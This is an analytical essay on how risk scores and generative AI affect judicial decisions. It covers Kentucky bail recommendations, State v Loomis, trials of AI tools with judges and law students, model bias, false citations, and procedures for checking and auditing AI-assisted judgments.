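Albright's explanation of why judges change their decisions starts from the fact that the public learns about only one kind of error. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, newspapers can report her mistake, but if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody finds out, including her. A judge who cares about her reputation therefore has a reason to be harsher than the risk justifies.

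The argument can be put as a judge choosing the type of bail with the smaller expected burden on her. For money bail, the expected burden is the probability that the defendant stays in jail, multiplied by the burden on her of detaining someone. For lenient bail, it is the probability that he misbehaves, multiplied by the blame she would get for having released him.

In this invented example, money bail would keep the defendant in jail with probability 0.5, and the judge counts detaining someone as a loss of 3 units, so her expected loss from money bail is 1.5. If released, he would misbehave with probability 0.2, and she counts the blame as a loss of 10 units, so her expected loss from leniency is 2. She sets money bail. The legislature then recommends lenient bail for people like him, so she can point to the recommendation if things go wrong. Suppose that halves her loss from blame, to 5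 units. Her expected loss from leniency falls to 1, and she releases him because she would bear less blame, even though her estimate of his risk is still 0.2.

Kentucky made it possible to test whether a recommendation changes decisions by reducing the consequences judges face for a mistake, or whether the score changes them by informing judges, which is the usual explanation. Officers could already tell judges the risk label before June 2011, and the law that introduced the recommendation did not change how they calculated it. If only information mattered, the recommendation should have had no effect. If the recommendation reduced the consequences of a mistake, lenient bail should have become more common for people labelled low or moderate risk and stayed the same for people labelled high risk.

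In about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, lenient bail for the low and moderate groups rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high group, from a base of 31%. Albright then compared people on either side of the line between moderate (13 points) and high (14 points). Before the law, those just under the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is an estimate of the recommendation's own effect.

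The estimate needs correcting because the law also obliged judges to consider the risk label, which some may have skipped before. Using a second cut-off, between low and moderate risk, Albright estimates that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining cases reduces the effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% in lenient bail for people near the line. A separate check used people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a label that they were low risk, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 points for them too.

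Albright makes a careful, strong case that recommendations have an effect that predictions do not. The evidence that blame explains this effect is weaker, because Albright infers it from the pattern of decisions and did not observe anyone being blamed. Experiments on whom the public blames are a separate line of research. Other motives would produce the same pattern. A judge may follow the legislature's recommendation because she thinks she should, or because agreeing requires no explanation and overriding requires a short one, which could matter on the twentieth call of the night. The later decline that Stevenson found also fits the theory poorly, since a recommendation should keep protecting judges from blame for as long as it is in place. But Kentucky stopped using the 2011 sheet in mid-2013, so the later years are not a clean test.

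Some evidence from elsewhere fits the theory. Albright notes that releases fell by half when a tool used by US immigration officials stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Elections allow a sharper test because they change the consequences of a mistake for the judge without changing the defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. A recommendation to detain gives judges a respectable reason for a tough decision, though they may be tougher before elections even without a tool.

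The American Constitution Society drew a related lesson from Kentucky. Its account of its report *Roadblock to Reform* attributes the failure of reforms like this one to pressure from politicised systems for choosing and retaining judges. A risk score can give a judge cover, but *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, starts from the premise that a score that misrepresents risk can damage the standing of the official who relies on it.

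Decisional accountability is supposed to make judges more careful by making them answer for their decisions. If Albright is right about the motive, a recommendation weakens that pressure when a judge follows it and strengthens it when she departs from it, whichever choice is correct. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature." The legislature can properly answer to voters for where it drew the line, but it never heard the defendant's case and cannot answer for the decision to apply the line to him. The judge can answer for that decision, but the recommendation would give her less reason to worry about it.

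In Kentucky this had the effect the legislature wanted. Judges it considered too cautious became less so, and anyone who thinks American courts jail too many people before trial will see that as a success. But a county that recommended detention for everyone above a low cut-off would give its judges the same cover for locking people up.

### When the judge knows worse

There is a serious argument that courts would do better if judges deferred to risk scores more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random.

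This undermines the usual defence of judicial discretion, that the judge has information the score leaves out. Most of these judges did have more information than the algorithm used, and it did not help them. If their overrides are about as good as random ones, a rule against overriding would prevent some needless jailing and some crime. An appeal would rarely correct an override, because each one looks sensible on its own. The judge mentions the defendant's attitude or unstable housing, and only a comparison of many cases shows that such reasons do not predict anything.

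The other 10% of judges are the best argument for keeping discretion. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. A ban on overrides would prevent everyone else's mistakes, but it would also prevent these judges' better decisions. A court could learn from these judges if it knew who they were, but it can only find out by tracking how each judge's decisions turn out. Judges would have good grounds to object if the people reading the results also decided on their reappointment.

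In Dane County, by contrast, the PSA alone did worse than the judge. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. The Dane County researchers tested a recommendation with a built-in cut-off that was harsher than the judge's own practice. A tool can rank people well by risk and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The mid-Atlantic study considered a range of cut-offs that covered the judges' own release rates, which is closer to a test of the ranking itself. Both studies count only missed court dates and new crimes. This is a fair measure for bail, where the law limits judges to considering little else, but a poor one for sentencing.

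Whether a judge should defer depends on the tool, its cut-off and the judge, so a court cannot rely on another city's answer. Where the tool is better than the judge, deference will improve decisions on average. The person in front of the judge can still ask why the average should settle his case, and a judge who deferred because it was safe cannot answer that question.

### The warnings in State v Loomis

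*State v Loomis* is the leading American decision on how a sentencing judge may use a risk score. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, on terms that let the judge take the dismissed charges into account. The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three of its risk measures. The report also included a warning, with emphasis, that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

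The prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including on supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement and the rest under supervision.

Loomis argued that this denied him due process because the company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret, the score describes groups rather than individuals, and it takes sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis had the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, such as how many times the police had arrested him. It held that a judge may use a score to help reach an individual sentence if the score is one factor among several.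 It also accepted that a tool that ignored the difference between men's and women's reoffending rates would misjudge both.

The answer on secrecy is only partly satisfying. Loomis could have shown that the true number of arrests was eleven, but he could not have argued that COMPAS gives arrests too much weight, because nobody outside the company knew the weight. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) observes that litigants who do not know how a system profiled them cannot say whether it relied on correct and reasonable grounds. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses this by giving people a right to "meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision about them. It covers systems that assist judges, whereas the comparable right in EU data protection law covers only decisions taken without human involvement.

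The Wisconsin court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may use it to find low-risk offenders whom they can keep out of prison, to set the terms of supervision, and to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, though it must not be the determining factor in that assessment. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

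Two of these rules are hard to separate. The score may influence whether a judge thinks an offender can live safely under supervision, but it must not influence whether the judge sends him to prison. For many defendants these are the same question, because a judge who concludes that an offender cannot live safely under supervision will normally send him to prison.

The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to carry a written warning that:

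- the company has invoked its trade secret to keep back how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
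- the corrections department's work on treatment, supervision and parole, and not sentencing, was the purpose for which its makers developed it.

The five warnings are true and worth knowing, but it is much less clear what a judge should do with them. A judge who reads that scores may be too high for minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a black defendant's eight as a seven, a five or nothing. One study the court cited, of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that black defendants were far more likely than white ones to get a wrongly high rating, though the company disputes it. Even a judge who accepted the study could not tell from it whether a particular defendant's rating was wrongly high. All five warnings are what Metikoš and van Domselaar call general explanations, which describe how a system works, rather than specific ones, which account for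 a particular output.

Loomis's own case is a small piece of evidence that warnings don't work. The report explicitly warned against a particular use of the score, and the prosecutor and the judge both appear, from what they said, to have used it that way. The Supreme Court, however, held that because the warning was in the report, the judge had been aware of the score's limits.

The court also relied on the judge's assurance, given at a later hearing, that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He explained that he had used it only to corroborate his own findings, and the court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. The judge may well have been right about the sentence, because the case against probation was strong without the score, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. But the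 judge never decided the case without the report, and he was no better placed than anyone else to know what he would have decided.

The best part of the judgment is the duty to name independent factors, because it lets an appeal court identify a sentence that rests on COMPAS alone. But a judge can almost always find independent factors that support a sentence near the one the score suggests, so an appeal court won't detect from them that the score tipped the decision. In her separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson argued for a fuller record of how the judge had used the tool, which would help appeal courts and give the defendant and the public an explanation they could understand. She also objected that the court had refused to let COMPAS's developer file a brief, although the case depended on how its product worked.

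### An invented court

In an invented court, judges decide 1,000 bail cases a year, either releasing or detaining the defendant in each. Before the court buys a scoring tool, someone runs it on the files without telling the judges and finds that they agree with it in 800 cases. Once the judges can see the score, agreement rises to 920. In this example, seeing the score never moved a judge away from the tool's result, so it changed the result in 120 cases. The tool was right in 60% of those.

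The court has then corrected 72 decisions and introduced 48 new errors, a net gain of 24 correct decisions. A sensible administrator would keep the tool based on those figures. But because of the new errors, some people are in jail who would otherwise have been at home, and others are free who will go on to commit a crime or miss court.

None of the 48 can show what happened to him, because nothing in the files shows whether the score changed the decision. The court has 920 files in which the judge agreed with the tool. In 800 of them she would have decided the same way without it. In the other 120 she would have decided differently, but those files contain the same kind of score, brief reasons and signature. Suppose every defendant in the 920 cases appealed and every judge answered, as the judge in Loomis's case did, that the result would have been the same without the score. The judges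 would be right in 87% of cases, and most of those who were wrong would believe their answer.

An appeal court would ask whether the evidence in the file supports the decision, and in a close case the evidence usually supports either result. Appeals therefore work as before against clear errors, but they do little when the score has changed a judge's decision in a case that reasonable judges might decide differently.

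A real court also could not tell that it had made a net gain of 24, because it would not know whether the tool was right in 60% of the moved cases, as the invented example assumes, or in 40%. At 40%, the same rise in agreement would produce 24 extra mistakes, and the judges would feel just as well supported.

### Making the score's influence visible

A judge could write down her provisional decision before she sees the score. The file would then show which decisions changed, and a judge who changed her mind would have a specific change to explain. In the invented court, a defence lawyer or an appeal court could look through a list of the 120 cases. None of the field studies described here tested this order. It might make judges cling to their first view, which would lead to worse decisions wherever the tool is better than they are.

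A court could also withhold the score in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did, for as long as the tool is in use. Comparing the two groups would show how much the score changes judges' decisions and whether it improves them, but not which individuals were affected. If the court does not yet know whether the score helps, neither group is clearly worse off, though some people will find it unfair that chance decides whether a judge sees the score.

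Kentucky's rule on reasons had the same fault as the Catalan one, because judges had to explain their decisions only when they departed from the recommendation. The file therefore had no explanation in just the cases where the score may have decided the outcome. Asking judges for one sentence whether they follow the recommendation or depart from it would remove the difference. The sentence should refer to something about the defendant, since "moderate risk, recommendation followed" includes nothing specific to him.

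These steps take little time, even in a bail system where judges decide on calls lasting a few minutes. For the first step in Kentucky, the officer would give the facts, ask the judge what she is inclined to do, note her answer, and only then read out the risk label.

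## Deciding with AI summaries, research and drafts

A risk score gives the judge one estimate to use or ignore, but generated text can supply the facts, the question, the law, the answer and the reasons for a decision. Among the federal judges who answered the American survey, 30% use AI for legal research, 15.5% to review documents, 7.3% for summaries and 5.5% for chronologies, according to the blog LawSites. Only 1.8% use it to draft documents that the court files, such as orders and opinions.

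### How a text can carry a decision

In the hypothetical eviction case, the AI summary left out an email in which the landlord's agent agreed to accept half rent. Suppose the judge now asks the same tool to draft the judgment.

The draft uses only the facts included in the summary. To notice the missing email, the judge would have to read the tenant's documents and look for anything that might help her case. A keyword search would work only if the judge already suspected an agreement and chose the right words.

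The draft also frames the issue. It opens with the question of whether disturbance from building work excuses a tenant from paying rent, and correctly states that it does not. But the case depends on whether the full rent was due in the first place. Checking the draft line by line would not reveal this, because every line is right. The judge would have to list the issues herself from the parties' papers and compare her list with the draft.

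The draft then proposes ordering the tenant out. A suggested answer tends to pull later judgments towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced decisions, and a later one in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an especially seductive anchor because it looks like something a lawyer would write. This is plausible, but it is commentary published by a company that sells legal AI, and the cited studies did not test drafts. A judge can notice the draft's pull only if she has her own answer to compare with it.

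An AI-generated draft can look finished even when it contains serious errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models' written decisions named the wrong panels and cited an article of the procurement law that does not exist. The judges who marked them noted that one "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A human assistant in a hurry tends to leave gaps or a note to check something, which warns the reader. To find the weak points in a generated draft, the judge has to check each statement against its source.

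Asking the tool to explain its output is no substitute for this. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish faithful explanations, which show how a system actually produced an output, from merely plausible ones. INACIA, a Brazilian system, sorts cases by legal merit and then generates reasons for the category it chose. Similarly, if a judge asks a chatbot why it left out a document, it will generate an answer that may have nothing to do with the real reason.

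### Trials with judges and law students

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in Pakistan. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes and links its answers to the passages it retrieved. They randomly assigned the judges to three groups. 1,197 judges received the chatbot and training in how to use it for judicial work, 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course.

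Judges who had access to the AI tool and training in it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges with access alone. Court statistics exist only by district, so the researchers compared districts with many trained judges to districts with few. A district where a fifth of the judges had the tool and the training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year (6.3% of the average) than a district where no judges had them. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1%.

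The researchers also collected about 4,000 of the participants' judgments and had a language model compare each judge's earlier and later work. The model rated the later judgment better in about 59% of pairs for judges with the tool and the training, compared with 42% for the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%).

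This is good evidence that judges who learn to use such a tool get through more cases, although the districts' exposure may partly reflect how many of their judges volunteered. It is weak evidence on whether the decisions were right. The model compared one judgment with another, so it would not reveal a fact that both the tool and the judge had missed. Appeals may not reveal it either, because litigants appeal when they think something went wrong, and the tenant in the eviction case might never learn that the email mattered. Reversals would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues cannot observe them yet because appeals in Pakistan take years.

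In the chat logs, nearly 60% of judges' prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the result and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges handed over substantive work, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an order without giving much input of their own. Training reduced open-ended legal questions, where invented law is a bigger risk, and increased summarising, which the course taught as a low-risk use. Summarising does carry less risk of invented law, but calling it low-risk underrates the chance that a summary leaves something out.

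No published trial seems to have tested whether sitting judges notice errors in AI text. The closest study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), tested 66 law students. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts request up to 30,000 of these a year, and the court's research attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements. The study's researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the amount should have been lower.

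The team built a tool that reads the filings and marks each requirement as satisfied or not, with quotations linked to the page they came from. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the tool were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but accepted some on requirements that students working alone would have got right.

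Averages can hide how well people spot defective claims, which are the ones the review is meant to find. The evidence on these is thinner because there were so few. In 18 reviews the company had asked for more in its request for judgment than in its original complaint, and students caught this 11 times without the tool and 17 times with it. In six reviews the company had not properly shown that it owned the debt, and students caught three with the tool and three without it.

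The tool's design probably explains much of the success. It works through a fixed list of requirements and flags any for which it finds no evidence. A person then checks those and can catch evidence the tool missed. An ordinary summary has no such list, so nothing in it shows that an email has been left out.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) had found something similar with 206 law students who read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while one-sentence summaries made no difference. Giving students both helped less than highlighting alone. The models are old, so the size of the effect is out of date, but one likely reason for it still holds, which is that a reader with a highlighted document still has the full text in front of her.

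It is unclear how far the Los Angeles results transfer to judges. Court staff have more practice than students, which might help them spot mistakes or might make them quicker to accept the tool's output without checking it. The students also had a checklist and more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys do. Debt claims depend on dates and sums that a reader can look up, while a judge who has to decide which witness to believe has nothing equivalent. The strongest point in the tool's favour is how poor the alternative was. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had granted all 92, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Assisted review can be much better than the court's earlier review even if it introduces new errors.

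### How models decide cases

If drafts influence judges, it matters which outcomes models tend to produce. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had earlier decided in an experiment. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent and hardly at all on sympathy. The judges were influenced "at the margins" by the defendant's good or bad attributes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

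The model arguably did better than the judges on this case, because a defendant's likeability should not decide a point of law. But the test included only 31 judges and used GPT-4o, an old model. It also began after much of the difficult work was done. Rapoport, writing with a federal judge, lists what the model and the judges received: a set of facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court opinion and the statute. Somebody had already chosen the facts, so the result doesn't show how well a model would pick them out of a real file.

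*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes the study's method as "elegant in its simplicity". Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, drafted the post, and the people who published it say they edited it lightly. The text looks finished, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone chose the compliment or just left it in.

Researchers have also tested whether irrelevant facts sway models. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) changed one detail at a time in short invented cases, gave each version to five models, and compared the effects with those found in earlier studies of people.

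| Detail that should not matter | Effect on the models | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody broke the woman's iPad: rating of her moral character, out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher | 0.5 higher |
| The company being sued is prestigious: compensation | 1.6 to 3.0 times as much | 3 times |
| The thief is a doctor instead of a receptionist: sentence | Between 0.3 years shorter and 1.1 years longer | 0.7 years longer |
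| The expert comes from Ohio State instead of Yale: likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points higher | 1.5 points higher |

The models favoured victims at least as much as people did and were mostly less influenced by prestige. The study is a small preprint by a high-school student, with about ten valid answers for each version of a case, and its comparison with people relies on other studies that used different stories. The variation between answers is more striking than the averages, with one model's awards against the company ranging from $20 million to $325 million. A judge would have to ask the same question several times to see this spread.

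*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice to the public, rather than to judges, on a question that courts decide. The researchers described a Czech divorce to four models and asked how the parents should share the children's time. In one version the parents were Adam and Eve, and in the other "Parent1" and "Parent2". The researchers then added a problem, such as depression or violence, to one parent or the other, and asked the question 20 times for each combination.

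With GPT-5 nano, the effect of the names depended on the parent's problem. A depressed parent got slightly less than half the parenting time, whether it was Adam or Eve. Adam got 2% on average when he was violent toward Eve, and Eve got 22% when she was violent toward Adam. Without the names, the parent in Adam's position got 15% and the one in Eve's got 5%, so adding the names reversed which violent parent got more time. Answers varied a lot between runs, between 9% and 20% of each model's answers were unusable, and the parents' circumstances differed in more than gender. Harašta and colleagues say the results are preliminary and do not establish causes.

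These models are small or superseded, so their figures should not be used to predict what a court's tool would do in late 2026, but the general problem doesn't depend on the figures. One judge's sympathies affect the cases in her own list, and colleagues with different sympathies partly balance them out. If a whole court drafts with one model, any bias in it pushes all the judges the same way. No single judgment would reveal the bias, because a judge can always give respectable reasons for leaving a violent parent some time with the children.

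### False citations and quieter errors

Judges who use AI for research mostly want to know how often it gets the law wrong, but reliable current figures for the main commercial tools are hard to find. Figures from before 2025 are for models that vendors have since replaced. The Los Angeles tool was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, but it answered narrow questions about a short file, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate AI is in open-ended legal research.

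In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender, a lawyer who represents people who cannot afford one, says that the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal databases, produce reasonable-sounding text but often cite real cases for principles that the cases do not support. One defender's experience can't establish an error rate, but it does show that tying a tool to a database of real cases doesn't ensure that it describes them correctly. An article in Lawfare calls judges' choices unsatisfactory: they can avoid the most advanced models, try them through personal accounts on consumer terms, or rely on the AI tools bundled with their research platform.

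Even a low error rate per citation can leave many judgments with a false citation. In an invented example, a tool drafts a judgment with 20 citations, each of which has an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the judge checks the citations and catches 80% of the false ones, each citation has a 0.2% chance of being false and going undetected, so the chance that at least one false citation remains falls to 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%. In a court that issues 1,000 such judgments a year, checking would reduce the number with a false citation from about 182 to about 39. Real errors probably cluster, because a tool that misunderstands a question may invent several cases at once. Fewer judgments would then be affected, but each would tend to contain more false citations.

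A court can estimate how often its own tool produces false citations. If staff check 300 generated citations and find none false, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a tool with a 1% rate would produce 300 citations with no false ones only about one time in twenty.

Some judges have already issued rulings that contained false citations, but these are the easiest of AI's errors to catch. Either the judge or the losing side's lawyer can search for each case to see whether it exists. A real case that does not support the point is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it. If 2% of the citations in the hypothetical drafts were of this kind, about a third of the drafts would contain at least one, and a check that only confirmed that each case exists would miss them all.

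Wrong emphasis is even harder to detect. Suppose the draft in the eviction case did mention the email, but in half a sentence after six paragraphs on the building work. A reader who checked every statement against its source would find nothing wrong. She would notice the problem only if she had read the file and formed her own view of what mattered most. Public defenders in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* similarly said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations are harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

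An omission, like the missing email, leaves nothing in the text to check, so finding it means comparing the text with the file. In the eviction case, that means comparing a few pages with 180. This takes more work as the file gets longer, whereas the work of checking citations depends on the length of the draft. The file was much longer in a challenge to Texas's 2021 election law on which Rodriguez, a federal judge in the state, used AI. That case had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript (Rodriguez, 2026).

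The size of the file is also a reason to use AI, because nobody can keep 5,000 pages in mind and a judge working without it will overlook things too. A tool can help her find them if she asks for the right thing. For example, she can ask it to "list every document that supports the tenant, with page numbers" and then read those passages herself, which helps correct for what the summary left out. An empty list, though, does not prove that there is nothing to find.

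### A checking procedure

A judge can protect herself against all four routes with the following steps, which cost very different amounts of time.

1. Form a provisional view before opening the draft. She reads what each party says in its own words and writes two or three lines on the issues, the likely result and the facts it depends on. This takes a few minutes in a simple case. It is the only step that gives her something to compare with the draft's framing and result. As with a risk score, she may cling to her first view, so she should write down what would change her mind.
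2. Read the primary documents. This catches omissions and wrong emphasis, and it is by far the most expensive step. Highlighting can make it faster without hiding anything. If the file is too long to read, she can ask each party to name the documents it relies on most, read those in full, and use the tool to search the rest for material that helps the losing side.
3. Check each authority. She confirms that it exists, that it supports the point, and that no later case has overruled it. At an assumed three minutes each, 20 citations take an hour. Software can confirm that a case exists, so her time should go to the few authorities without which the result would change.
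4. Note the changes. She records in a line or two what she altered in the draft and why. If the software keeps both versions, this costs almost nothing, and it is the raw material for finding out later whether she was checking.

Judges are most likely to skip the second step. The judges in the Pakistani trial reported deciding an average of 115 cases a month and spending 16.2 hours a week on research and writing, or about 37 minutes a case. Nobody can read a long file, check 20 authorities and write a judgment in that time. A court with such a caseload should choose carefully which documents to summarise with AI, and should reserve full reading for cases where someone could lose a home, a child or their liberty.

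The first step seems worth the time it takes nearly everywhere, though no trial has tested it for AI drafts. Wu (2026) reports in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that Rodriguez usually begins preparing for a hearing by having an AI tool produce a timeline of the case and a list of the parties' claims. His clerks used to spend between 30 minutes and an hour on the chronology, and the dates in an AI timeline are easy to check. The list of claims needs more care because it frames the dispute. A judge could read the opening pages of each side's main filing before she looks at the list and still save nearly as much time.

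### Auditing whether judges check

A court can require all four steps without knowing whether anyone follows them, and it cannot find out from public confidence. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to assess decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A court could therefore reassure much of the public with a review that was little more than a signature, so it needs another way to check the quality of its reviews.

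Agreement rates mislead if a court uses them alone. In another invented example, two judges each receive 100 AI drafts and change the result in five, so both agree with the tool 95% of the time. A colleague then decides all 100 cases for each judge from the original files, without seeing the drafts, and finds that the tool was wrong in eight. The first judge had corrected five of the eight. The second had corrected one, and her other four changes replaced correct results with wrong ones. The audit therefore has to measure agreement separately for right and wrong drafts, and somebody must work out independently which drafts were right.

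Review times are easier to collect, and can show that a judge did not have time to check. A Los Angeles debt file averages about 55 pages, so a four-minute review allows little more than four seconds a page. Long times don't prove that the judge checked, because a document can stay open unread, and a short time may be enough for an experienced judge in a plain case. If drafts get longer while review times fall and agreement stays the same, the court should look more closely.

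Random selection makes the audit fair and hard to prepare for. Judges who know that any case may be audited have a reason to check all of them, and the sample represents the court's ordinary work instead of the cases that went wrong. A court can also plant errors, such as an omitted document, in the files of finished cases and use them in training. It should not do this in live cases, where a judge who missed the error would harm a real person.

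The main limit is sample size. If the tool is wrong in 8% of cases, a sample of 100 contains about eight errors, too few to conclude much about one judge. Pooling the results for a whole court gives better figures and protects independence, because a minister or an appointments board cannot use them against an individual. But pooled results can conceal a judge who never checks the tool's work. It seems best for senior judges to see individual patterns and offer training, and for the public to see the court's totals.

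Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes something similar for US government agencies. Under what he calls "deference to audit", courts reviewing an agency's use of AI would check whether the agency had audited it against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. He would also require fresh procedure when a model update amounts to changing the rule the model applies. That requirement applies easily to courts, since a court's audit results are out of date once the vendor replaces the model. Deference to audit is less well suited to them. An agency applies a policy across thousands of cases, so it makes sense to evaluate the policy by its overall results. But a litigant is entitled to have her own case considered, and an audit showing that judges catch 80% of errors doesn't show whether they caught an error in hers.

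Courts can manage audits if they keep them small. In Los Angeles, trained law students took an average of 14.1 minutes to check a debt case against the researchers' guidelines, and three students checked each case so that two could outvote one who made a mistake. At that rate, re-examining a random 200 of the court's 30,000 requests would take about 141 hours in total.

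## Giving reasons when a machine helped to write them

An audit can show how well a court's judges check AI drafts on average, but a tenant who loses her home has only the judgment in her own case, and she is legally entitled to reasons in it.

### What the duty requires

The European Court of Human Rights reads a duty to give reasons into Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, though the Convention doesn't mention one. Judges must answer the arguments that could decide the case but need not answer the rest. How much they must write depends on the kind of decision. An appeal court can sometimes adopt the lower court's reasons, and the European Court has accepted thin reasons where a defendant sat through the whole trial and could work out why he was convicted. The standard is mostly formal, so the European Court does not generally ask whether the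 reasons are correct.

Australian common law requires judges, but not ministers or officials, to give reasons. In a 2024 appeal, *Atanaskovic Hartnell v Kelly*, Justice Logan suggested that this is because giving reasons is part of judging, whereas some executive orders, such as a battlefield command, need instant obedience. Hearsay's *Decision Set Aside on Appeal for Uncritical ‘Cut and Paste’* reproduces long passages from his judgment, including three purposes that another judge, McHugh, gave for reasons in 1987. Those purposes are to let the parties see how far the judge understood and accepted their arguments, to let appeal courts and the public scrutinise the decision, and to let people predict how judges will decide similar cases.

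Australian courts assess whether a judge's reasons are adequate by what they tell the losing side. The Victorian Court of Appeal held in 2002 that a judge must explain why they rejected at least that side's main arguments on the issues that decide the case. The judge need not address every point that counsel raises, and a gap in the reasons matters only if it concerns one of those issues. In 2024 another appeal court held that reasons are inadequate if, read as a whole, they don't show that the judge "gave independent and impartial consideration to the evidence and the issues".

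English judges say much the same. Sir Stephen Sedley holds that a reasoned judgment exists mainly "to explain to the unsuccessful party why they have lost", and that even a party with no case deserves that much respect.

All three bodies of law therefore concentrate on the text and how it treats the losing party, and contain little about how the judge produced it.

### What reasons are for

In *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?*, Hendrickx (2024) identifies transparency, accountability and legitimacy as three goals of the duty to give reasons. Reasons serve transparency when a reader can follow how the judge got from the evidence to the result. They serve accountability because having to publish them makes it harder for a judge to decide arbitrarily and gives critics and appeal courts something to test. They serve legitimacy when the public accepts the authority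 of judges, most of whom it did not elect, because it can see that their decisions rest on law.

An AI draft affects the three goals differently. In the eviction case, where the tool left out the agent's email about half rent, transparency suffers most, because the reasoning that readers can follow is not how the judge reached the decision. Accountability partly survives, because an appeal court can still test what the text contains. Legitimacy depends a good deal on whether people find out how the reasons were written. Hendrickx concludes that drafting tools can strengthen legitimacy as well as weaken it, and lists quicker and cheaper justice among the benefits of AI in courts.

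The uses of AI that Hendrickx collects affected the courts' reasoning to different degrees. A Colombian judge asked ChatGPT legal questions in a 2023 case about whether an autistic child's parents could claim healthcare benefits. An Indian judge asked it for a summary of the case law when he refused bail to a man accused of murder. In 2024 a Dutch court asked it factual questions to calculate damages. A summary of case law can be checked against the cases, but a court that takes a figure from a chatbot may be unable to explain where the figure came from.

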